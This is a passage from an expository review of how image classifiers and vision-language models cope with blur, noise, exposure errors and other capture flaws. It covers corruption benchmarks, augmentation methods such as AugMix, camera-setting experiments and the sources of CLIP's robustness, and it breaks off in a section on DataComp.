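CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

E(s, c) is the network's error rate on corruption c at strength s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and written as a percentage. An mCE of 77 means that the network makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it is wrong 77% of the time. The relative mCE compares how much the two networks' errors increase from clean to corrupted images.

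| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet overall, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The ResNeXt networks lost less. All four learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so ResNeXt did better because of its design and size. A shortage of flawed training images may explain why the networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't determine how vulnerable they are. Erol cites similar evidence from 84 versions of CLIP, where sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the part that processes images.

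Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, looked for a training method that would help with corruptions it did not include. AugMix makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with one to three random operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. It mixes the copies with random weights, then mixes the result with the original. During training, the network sees the original and two such mixtures, and the quantity it has to minimise is

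L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting something other than the correct label y from the original image. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows as the predictions for the three versions (p₀, p₁ and p₂) differ more, and λ sets its weight. The network therefore learns to give the same answer regardless of how the image has been altered.

Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur and changes in brightness or contrast out of AugMix because ImageNet-C contains them. AugMix still lowered the mCE of a newly trained ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The corruption error fell from 84 to 66 for motion blur and from 82 to 70 for defocus blur.

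Some AugMix images contain a crude kind of blur, even though blur isn't added as a separate step. Averaging several shifted copies of a picture is a convolution, with a kernel of a few separate points instead of a disc or line. The result is therefore better evidence that varied training images help than that the network needed no experience of blur.

In the 2016 blur experiments, VGG-16 gained 21 points on strong defocus from training on camera shake, so it had learned something that carried over. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also cite these experiments as evidence that networks merely memorise the corruptions they train on, but that claim fits the results of Geirhos and colleagues better.

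*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which produces stranger images. It passes each photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, while randomly changing that network's internal numbers and signals. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that would be hard to design by hand. The classifier then trains on the distorted and original images together. The paper also tested changes in location. When classifiers trained on North American shopfronts had to recognise French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and the augmentation methods, which vary image quality but add no new kinds of object, didn't help much.

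### Computed flaws and real ones

Software usually applies one blur kernel to the whole picture. In a real photograph, defocus depends on how far each object is from the plane of focus, so a packet may be blurred while the table behind it is sharp. If the camera twists, the edges of the picture blur more than the centre. Vasiljevic and colleagues acknowledged this and used uniform blur because it was easier to analyse. Their method also starts from photographs that somebody had aimed, lit and chosen to upload, such as those in ImageNet, and blurring them does not change the scenes they show.

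Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at strengths 1 to 5, and found that the same setting could produce very different amounts of blur. They also measured how much the ImageNet-C corruptions changed photographs from COCO. By two of their three measures, glass blur was slightly stronger at level 1 than at level 2. This supports the suspicion that odd strength settings contributed to Saxena and colleagues' finding that mild glass blur harmed VLMs more than severe glass blur. These settings can't fully explain the finding, because level 5 was stronger than level 1 by all three measures.

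Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues compared computed blur with real blur in 1,000 photographs from Flickr, which they found by adding "blurry" to the names of objects. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that computed blur is a good guide to real blur, because networks rank in a similar order on the two. But adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much more on computed blur, where it lowered the average error from 55% to 45%, than on real blur, where it lowered the error from 54.2% to 51.7%.

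That is even less than the 4.2 points that Bafghi and Gurari's models gained on blurred VizWiz photographs for every 10 points they gained on ImageNet-C. The Flickr test has its own weakness, since its photographers knew their pictures were blurred and chose to upload them, perhaps because they liked the effect. Researchers have since tested these augmentation methods on photographs taken with deliberately varied camera settings.

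### Vision transformers and VLMs

VGG-16 and ResNet are convolutional networks, but many current models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining test on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each copy with blur or noise at one of three strengths, and tested them on 1,000 other photographs.

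The original model named 64.9% of the blurred photographs correctly with its first guess. Fine-tuning on the mildest blur raised this to 72.5%, and fine-tuning on the strongest raised it to 75.3%. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the overall gain is clear but the advantage of stronger blur is less certain. Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy with noise. Training on noise likewise made little or no difference to accuracy with blur, which suggests that extra training alone does not explain the gain.

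Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, even though the copies were fine-tuned only on flawed ones. In a similar test, VGG-16's accuracy had fallen to 16%. The amount of training may explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues made at most ten passes through 10,000 images, while Vasiljevic and colleagues made three passes through more than a million.

For VLMs the evidence is less direct. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, "presumably" because their large training sets contain such images, though noise, blur and snow affect them more. This explanation applies the critics' causal claim to success instead of failure, and it too needs a test that varies the training images. Having such images in training also makes ImageNet-C less useful as a test of unfamiliar flaws, a problem that the makers of a newer benchmark, LAION-C, tried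 to avoid.

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds a training exercise that works on the model's internal representation of a picture. It tests this on two kinds of VLM, based on LLaVA and Qwen-2.5-VL. The retrained models did better than the ordinary versions on all 11 tests under noise, blur, weather effects and digital defects. On MMStar, one of these tests, corruption lowered the ordinary model's score by 4.2 points, from 33.7% to 29.5%, and the retrained model's by 1.5 points, from 36.8% to 35.3%. MMStar is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives about 25% and the ordinary model's score had little room to fall.

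This experiment doesn't test whether the VLMs' training data lacked blurred photographs. To test that, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a VLM on blurred pictures of labels and another on sharp versions of the same pictures, then compare how well the two copies read blurred labels. If the copy trained on blurred pictures did no better, that would be evidence against Garg and colleagues' explanation.

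Some of the accuracy loss may be avoidable without retraining on flawed images. CLIP represents each picture as a list of numbers, and Bao, Deng and He (2025) found in *Mint* that these lists become more alike as corruption gets worse, even for pictures of different objects, which makes the categories harder to tell apart. Their method adjusts the model during use to separate the categories again, and it improved accuracy on several corruption tests. It doesn't need the correct labels because it works from the model's own provisional guesses.

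## Experiments that change the camera settings

Software can only alter an existing photograph. If the sensor collected too little light, brightening the file also brightens the noise. If part of the scene was so bright that the sensor reached its maximum value, software can't restore the detail there. Experiments with a controlled camera avoid this problem by photographing the same scene repeatedly under different light or settings.

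Wu and Tsotsos (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* because they thought the common datasets contained mostly well-lit, properly exposed pictures. They photographed five objects, including a bicycle and a potted plant, with 64 combinations of camera settings at each of seven light levels. This produced only 2,240 images, according to *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*. Later experiments used far more images and tested far more models.

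### What shutter speed, ISO and aperture do

Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light. A longer exposure gives a brighter picture, but any movement during it, including the photographer's hand, causes blur. ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. A higher ISO brightens the picture without collecting more light, so noise becomes easier to see. Aperture is the width of the lens opening. A wider opening lets in more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. A smaller aperture number means a wider opening, so f/5 lets in more light than f/16.

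Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the brightness. A photograph at f/8, ISO 400 and 1/60 of a second is about as bright as one at f/8, ISO 200 and 1/30 of a second. The second has less noise, but camera shake is more likely to blur it because the exposure is twice as long. Two pictures can therefore be equally bright and still differ in noise, motion blur or focus.

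The main experiments keep the camera and the scene still. They produce dark, bright and noisy pictures, but none with camera shake, bad framing or rotation. Few of the VizWiz photographs were too dark or too bright, so these experiments provide little evidence about the most common flaws in blind users' photographs.

### Retraining on real captures

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs one at a time on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, first on automatic exposure and then at fixed combinations of three camera settings. They used 64 combinations for the 1,000 photographs meant for training and 27 for the 1,000 meant for testing. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 captures.

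They then fine-tuned six copies of ResNet-50 on different versions of the 1,000 training photographs. For three of the copies, they replaced half of the images with captures from the screen. They also applied ordinary cropping, resizing and flipping to the images for all six. The basic software changes in the table alter colours and tones, and the strong ones add AugMix and DeepAugment.

| Fine-tuning images | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Real captures |
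|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Originals with basic software changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Originals with strong software changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half captures, with basic software changes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Half captures, with strong software changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

This is one of the most direct tests of the claim that a lack of flawed training images causes failures. The captures replaced originals rather than adding to them, so the network, the kinds of object and the number of images stayed the same. Training on real captures raised accuracy on other real captures by 6.2 points without lowering it on ordinary photographs. The test captures came from different photographs than the training captures and used different shutter speeds and ISO values, so the network had not just memorised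 them.

Some of the test captures are nearly unreadable, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was right only about 5% of the time at its worst settings. But DINOv2-g, a much larger network, was right on 79.6% of the captures at the 27 fixed settings without any training on ImageNet-ES, so most of the captures must still have contained enough information to name the object. Fine-tuning on captures closed about a fifth of the roughly 30-point gap between the first copy of ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g.

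A larger experiment might close more of the gap. Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to computed defocus, but they used more than a million photographs, while Baek and colleagues started from 1,000. Baek and colleagues also excluded training captures that scored as too distorted to identify on an automatic similarity measure, but kept captures of every kind in the test set.

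However, part of the gain may come from ResNet-50 adapting to the look of a photographed screen, such as its pixel grid and colours, rather than to changes in exposure. Every capture, in training and in testing, shows the same screen through the same camera. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on only well-exposed captures would show how much of the 6.2 points comes from adapting to the screen's look.

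### Do software changes help with real captures?

In the third row of the table, strong data augmentation in software raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but left accuracy on real captures about the same. Baek and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier work on AugMix and DeepAugment.

The paper's tests of finished models make it hard to conclude from 1,000 fine-tuning photographs that software changes don't help with real flaws. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment throughout, not only in a short fine-tuning, scored 61.4% on the real captures, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper lists a larger version of ImageNet as the augmented model's training data, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

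Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compared computed and real flaws image by image. They took photographs that a classifier had named correctly, corrupted them with software, and ranked them by the probability the classifier still gave the right label. They then checked which of the same photographs the classifier got wrong after they were recaptured with a camera. On average across 44 classifiers and fairly mild camera conditions, the fifth with the lowest probabilities contained 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% of those on print recaptures, compared with the 20% expected for a random fifth.

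Computed and real flaws thus cause failures on many of the same photographs, but much of this overlap exists because some photographs are hard to classify in general. Ranking the photographs by the classifier's confidence on the undamaged originals alone found 58% and 36% of the failures.

### Real objects at different exposures

For SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed real objects instead of a screen. They chose ten categories that appear in both ImageNet and COCO, such as cups, ties, laptops and phones. For each category they arranged ten scenes, each with two to five objects of that kind against a plain background. They photographed the 100 scenes in bright and dim light with up to 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures, and kept 37,558 pictures after discarding those that were almost entirely black or white.

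They sorted these by how many stops brighter (+) or darker (−) the exposure was than the one that the camera chose automatically.

Only two of the 23 classifiers, both versions of CLIP, had about the same average accuracy on SNAP as on ImageNet. The accuracy of the others fell by 10% to 50%. But on photographs within two stops of the automatic exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. The objects are the same at every exposure, so the exposure must account for the fall in accuracy for these eight.

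The exposures range from −5, which is 1/32 of the right amount of light, to +8, which is 256 times the right amount. A phone on automatic exposure would rarely be so far off. The overall averages therefore show how the models cope with severe exposure errors, and the results near zero are a better guide to ordinary use.

Classifiers did worse on dark photographs than on bright ones. The most resistant model, a large ConvNeXt trained by CLIP's method on two billion image-text pairs from LAION, was right more than 70% of the time even on nearly black and nearly white pictures. Its training used little data augmentation. Kotseruba and Tsotsos link its resistance to the wide range of exposures they found in LAION, but the size of the model and its training set could also explain it.

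Architecture mattered less. VGG-16 and a vision transformer have very different designs, but they performed similarly when both had learned from ImageNet.

The 16 object detectors, which also have to locate each object, lost performance even within two stops of the automatic exposure. They did worse on bright photographs than on dark ones, the reverse of the classifiers. Most of the losses came from failing to recognise objects, while their boxes stayed fairly accurate. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that ImageNet is the cause, because most of the detectors include a network first trained on it and their errors vary with exposure much as the classifiers' errors do.

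### Old phones

Some of the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and SNAP comes from differences in the objects photographed, not the light. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, and its "phone" category consists largely of flip phones and phones with keyboards. Many of the classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly identified fewer than 30% of SNAP's modern phones, often labeling them as iPods.

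Phones are one of ten categories, so if a classifier gets 30% of them right instead of 90%, its overall accuracy falls by about 6 points. That would explain a good part of a small drop but little of a large one. The problem with phones doesn't affect comparisons between exposures much, since the same phones appear in all of them.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only CLIP models without ImageNet fine-tuning named the modern phones correctly. The other models' errors clearly came from a gap in the training images, but the gap was a lack of new phones, not a lack of flawed photographs.

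### Different answers to nearly identical pictures

Because different settings can give the same exposure, SNAP has many groups of photographs that look almost identical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked whether each model gave consistent answers within a group. They divided the standard deviation of the model's scores by their average and counted a group as inconsistent if the result was above 1.

By this measure, some classifiers were inconsistent on more than 20% of the groups, and even the five best on nearly 10%. The true extent is larger, because the measure misses many changes of answer. If a classifier is right on a share p of the photographs in a group, the ratio is

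√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p) / p)

The score √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of pictures classified correctly, is above 1 only if p is below one half. Suppose a group has ten pictures of the same cups. A classifier that is right on four of them scores √(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 1.2 and counts as inconsistent. One that is right on eight scores 0.5, so it counts as consistent even though its answer changed on two of the pictures.

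The pictures in a group differ, since a high ISO adds noise and the aperture changes what is in focus. But the differences look small, and they affected models on well-exposed photographs too.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They hid 95% of each photograph, so that networks could no longer recognize its content, and trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal representations of what was left. The classifier could still predict the exposure, aperture and ISO better than chance. In whole photographs, traces of how a photograph was taken affected which pictures a model treated as similar. On average, 70% of the ten photographs that CLIP represented as closest to a given one came from the same type of camera (phone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2.

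Ramos and colleagues found that such traces can help or harm a model, depending on whether they correlate with the objects. If most of the reference pictures of cups came from one kind of camera, a laptop photographed with that camera would look slightly more like a cup to the model. A training set with a narrow range of settings for some objects could have this effect, and critics could fairly cite it in support of their view. But nobody has yet shown that it causes the inconsistent answers in SNAP.

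### People and vision-language models

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 13 fairly small open VLMs and 43 people what kind of object a picture showed and how many there were. Some of the questions came with answer options. Each person saw 200 pictures, shown as briefly as in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

| | Average over all exposures | Highest on well-exposed pictures |
|---|---|---|
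| People | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74% | 78% |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68% | 77% |

People did better than the models on well-exposed pictures but worse on average, because they could only guess on the darkest pictures, which looked black on the monitor. They stayed accurate on overexposed pictures and beat nearly all the VLMs there. Those pictures must still have contained enough information, so the models' errors on them count as real failures.

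A model receives each pixel of a dark picture as a number from 0 to 255, and it can distinguish a value of 3 from a value of 9 although both look black on a screen. This probably explains why models could name objects that people could not see. Human recognition is also a poor test of whether a dark photograph has lost its information, because a person might recognise the object after brightening the file.

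Trouble naming objects is not the main cause of the gap on well-exposed pictures. When the question was multiple-choice, four VLMs scored higher than the best human result of 98.3%. Some of the other errors came from the format of the answers. Several VLMs often wrote a long explanation when asked for a single number, and the scoring marked those answers wrong.

### Choosing settings to suit the model

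If a model fails on a badly exposed picture, the camera could take another one. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, built a method called Lens that does this without retraining. It takes pictures of a scene at several settings, runs the model on each, and keeps the picture that gives the most confident answer:

chosen setting = the p for which max P(c | x_p) is largest

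Here x_p is the picture taken at setting p, and the maximum is over the categories c the model can predict. Suppose a model's top answer to one picture is "mug" with a probability of 0.55, and its top answer to a darker picture is "cup" with 0.82. Lens keeps the darker picture and answers "cup". Lens doesn't need the correct label to do this, but it will go wrong when the model is confident and mistaken.

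Baek, Han and colleagues made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to test Lens. They printed 1,000 ImageNet photographs and took 192,000 photographs of the prints under six kinds of lighting. Prints reflect light, as most household objects do, while a screen gives off its own. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, which was 90.7% on the original photographs.

| How the settings were chosen | Screen captures | Print captures |
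|---|---|---|
| Camera's automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average over 27 fixed settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for all pictures and models | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens did far better than automatic exposure on both datasets. On the prints, however, it was only 1.5 points better than a single well-chosen setting, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding the camera's poor automatic settings.

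The last row exaggerates what any method could achieve. It counts a picture as correct if the model was right at any of the 27 settings, which gives the model 27 chances to be right by luck. That is probably one reason the screen captures score higher than the originals.

Taking all 27 pictures needs about 2.4 seconds. Baek, Han and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by using only fast shutter speeds. ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed on the screen captures (from 73.8% to 73.7%) but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on the prints, although they say that accuracy held up.

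Speed matters for hand-held phones. *ADEPT* (2026) describes Lens as a method for nearly still scenes. *ADEPT* instead adjusts exposure continuously for models that estimate distance, using the scores of recent pictures. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025) optimises the camera hardware together with the exposure control.

### How much depends on the size of the print

The results for prints now need a large correction. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the 1,000 photographs. They used all four combinations of two print sizes and two zoom settings, with five strengths of light. A typical small print was about 2 centimetres wide, and the large ones were about 13. The table gives averages over the same 12 classifiers.

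| Captures of the 20 photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

With large prints, accuracy with automatic exposure stayed above 86% even as the light ranged from very weak to full strength. Much of the low accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse therefore seems to come from how its makers printed and photographed the images. Their full procedure is not public, but their cropped pictures have about as few pixels as those of the small prints, and are darker and blurrier than any Yuan and colleagues took.

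Lens no longer had an advantage in any of the four set-ups. One possible reason is that the camera in the original experiment set its exposure for the whole white page, which would leave a small dark picture in the middle underexposed. Yuan and colleagues could not check this because they had only the cropped images.

They also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars under three kinds of light. Automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. With only 12 combinations of object and light, this is weak evidence that Lens does worse, but Lens did not show the large gain it had on the prints.

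Augmentation appeared to help much more on small prints than on large ones. On small prints in wide view with automatic exposure, the ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 64.3%, and the ordinary version scored 20.0%. On large prints, the two scored 71.0% and 70.0%. The sample is small, but this suggests that augmentation helped with the loss of fine detail and hardly at all with the changes in light.

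### Settings that make pictures look like training images

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, replaced confidence with a different way of choosing pictures. Their method compares the outputs of the first three layers of CLIP for each capture with the average outputs for ImageNet photographs:

S = −(1/L) · Σ (‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖σ² − σ₀²‖²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a layer's outputs for the new capture, μ₀ and σ₀² are the corresponding values for ImageNet, and the sum runs over the L = 3 layers. A capture scores highest when CLIP's early layers respond to it much as they do to ImageNet photographs. The method keeps the five best of 27 captures, makes many cropped and flipped versions of them, and takes a vote among the most confident predictions.

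CLIP was right on 87.6% of the original photographs, but on only 49.0% of the screen captures and 37.7% of the print captures with automatic exposure. The new method reached 87.9% on screen captures and 67.3% on print captures. It starts from a version of CLIP with improved prompts, which scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, so the method added about 3 points over Lens. Changing the brightness and colours of the automatic captures in software did not help, and usually lowered accuracy slightly.

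This is expected if models do best on pictures that resemble their training images. But the darkest and most washed-out captures are also the least like ImageNet, so selecting pictures by this score also removes those that have lost information, which no training could have helped with. CLIP also wasn't trained on ImageNet. Its training images are not public, so Im and colleagues used ImageNet as a stand-in. Using LAION instead made little difference.

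### What counts as a good photograph

The captures that a model classifies most accurately don't always look good to people. In Baek, Park and colleagues' experiment, some of the settings with the highest accuracy gave pictures so pale that their subjects were hard to see, while some of the settings with the lowest accuracy gave pictures that were easier to make out. In the print experiment by Baek, Han and colleagues, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 64% to 67% of the captures that Lens chose under three of the lighting conditions, although many looked too dark or too bright. It correctly classified only 20% to 49% of the captures from automatic exposure or a setting that looked better to people.

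These comparisons rest on the researchers' own impressions of example pictures, because neither team asked people to name the objects or rate the captures. Automatic exposure is also a poor substitute for human preference here, because it often produced dark captures of the prints. On the large prints of Yuan and colleagues, the models did about as well with automatic exposure as with the best fixed setting.

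Larger studies of image quality also disagree about how far people and models differ. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) tested 75 models on 2.5 million samples and concluded that quality measures based on human vision do not capture what models need. Ding (2026), in *ML-CLIPSim*, built a measure from models' preferences between distorted images, and it still agreed fairly well with human judgements.

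The "quality" of a photograph can therefore mean how it looks to people or how it affects a model. The flaws that crowdworkers noted in VizWiz are visible to people, but a model may recognize what is in a photograph that looks black to a person, and it may change its answer between two photographs that look the same. Counting visible flaws in ImageNet or COCO would show whether the datasets lack the kind of photograph that blind people often take, but not whether they lack the variation that makes a model reliable. That variation may include differences in noise and camera settings that no worker would notice.

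## Comparing models trained on different image collections

Retraining a network on blurred copies of its training images shows that it can learn from blurred images, but not what happens when a model learns from a different collection of real photographs, which critics want dataset makers to provide. Researchers can run the many existing models trained on ImageNet, Flickr or the open web on the same tests. Comparing them is difficult because they rarely differ only in their training images.

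### What helped 204 classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on seven sets of unaltered photographs and video frames that differ from ImageNet. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual 1.2 million images. They asked which models scored above the trend line and so had effective robustness.

Among standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test of Recht and colleagues, almost perfectly, and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well. Most robustness methods left models on the same trend line. Models that resisted synthetic corruptions well were only slightly more likely to do well on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24). Resistance to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors, but training on these corruptions did little to raise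 accuracy on the new photographs above the trend line.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes, had partial success on video. On two sets of video frames, where a model had to be right on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, it gave effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on average. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50 models did worse on those worst frames than standard ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points.

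Training on more data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Several models trained on much larger collections, including some trained on a billion Instagram images, had effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points. For one model trained with the help of 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on JFT was slightly less robust than expected (−0.23 points), so the collection alone can't explain the gain.

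To separate the effect of dataset size from that of variety, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, and on as few as 125 of its 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More images of the same kind therefore move a model along the trend line without lifting it above. The experiment included no dataset larger than ImageNet, so it can't rule out an effect that begins at larger sizes.

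### Few of these tests involve flawed photographs

Most of the research on training collections uses the same handful of tests, and their makers built them to study other kinds of shift.

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet's test | Capture conditions involved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, chosen by a close copy of the original procedure | None deliberately |
| ObjectNet | Random viewpoints, object rotations and backgrounds | Viewpoint; workers had to reject blurry pictures |
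| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Frames from videos | Probably movement and focus, but without labels for them |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Unknown mixture |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | None |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | None |

A model can become much more accurate on sketches and sculptures without getting any better at recognizing a tin in a blurred photograph. The most relevant result is still from VizWiz-Classification, where the ten models trained on larger datasets had no real effective robustness to the change from clean to flawed photographs.

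### Why CLIP held up better

CLIP was the first model to depart clearly from the trend. Standard ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. Because CLIP differs from those models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption rather than another.

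To test the effect of captions, researchers needed images with both captions and category labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one network on the captions using CLIP's method and another on the category labels of the same photographs. Both networks fell on roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

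They then did the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP's method gives robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

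Changing the prompts made no real difference to robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet images alone. Earlier experiments with random fractions of a dataset had already given evidence against dataset size as the cause. The remaining explanation was the kind of images, which Fang and colleagues consider the dominant cause.

This supports the critics' general point that training images determine much of a model's robustness. It is weaker evidence about image quality, because the photographs with recovered captions and those in YFCC all came from Flickr, where people had already chosen which pictures to upload. If they mostly left out blurry ones, both collections should have similarly few, and the extra robustness from training on YFCC must come largely from something else. The obvious candidates are ImageNet's search terms, its voting and its fixed list of categories.

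One weakness of this result is that the network trained on ImageNet captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, much lower than OpenAI's models. Another is that using ImageNet as the standard test may exaggerate the robustness of models trained on other images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

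### Mixing collections

If variety helps, training on several collections combined should produce a more robust model than training on any one of them. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models separately on six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web, one of them LAION. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million image-text pairs.

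No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps, the Reddit collection, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet result hints that viewpoint may matter, because RedCaps draws on 350 hand-picked forums that mostly contain photographs, and people who post there may show their own belongings as they lie on the table. But the sources also differ in their objects and captions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

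Mixing image-text pairs from Flickr and LAION did not combine the strengths of the two sources. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from each had a trend line between those of models trained on either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that sorts images into two categories. Accuracy on the shifted test depends on accuracy on the standard test as follows:

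Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. θ is the direction that separates the two categories in the training images, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions that separate them in the standard and shifted tests. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test.

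In an invented example, the signal is equally strong in both tests, and the cosines are 0.9 for the standard test and 0.6 for the shifted one. The fraction is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. A model with 84% accuracy on the standard test gets about 75% on the shifted one. A bigger training set of the same kind might raise these accuracies to 98% and 91%, but the fraction stays at 0.67 because it doesn't depend on the number of training images.

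The formula also distinguishes between two competing explanations for a reduced slope. If blur destroys information, ρ₂ falls, and more training images won't restore the slope. Unsuitable training images instead make cos(θ₂, θ) low, which different images can correct. Mixing two collections averages their directions, so the resulting slope lies between the slopes for each collection alone.

This could mean that mixing flawed photographs into a clean collection dilutes the benefit of the flawed ones. The blur experiments were more encouraging, since VGG-16 did well on both sharp and defocused images after training on a mixture. The simplified model uses the same direction for every image, whereas a real network can learn to treat sharp and blurred pictures differently. Nguyen and colleagues also mixed whole sources, which differ in far more than one flaw.

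### Large collections and well-chosen ones

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) fixed the training procedure and varied only the data. It gathered 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web and trained CLIP models on different selections from them. The table also includes a later selection from *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), which trained a separate model to choose the images. All five CLIP models have the same architecture and were trained on about 13 billion examples, counting repeats, so images in the smaller collections were repeated more often.

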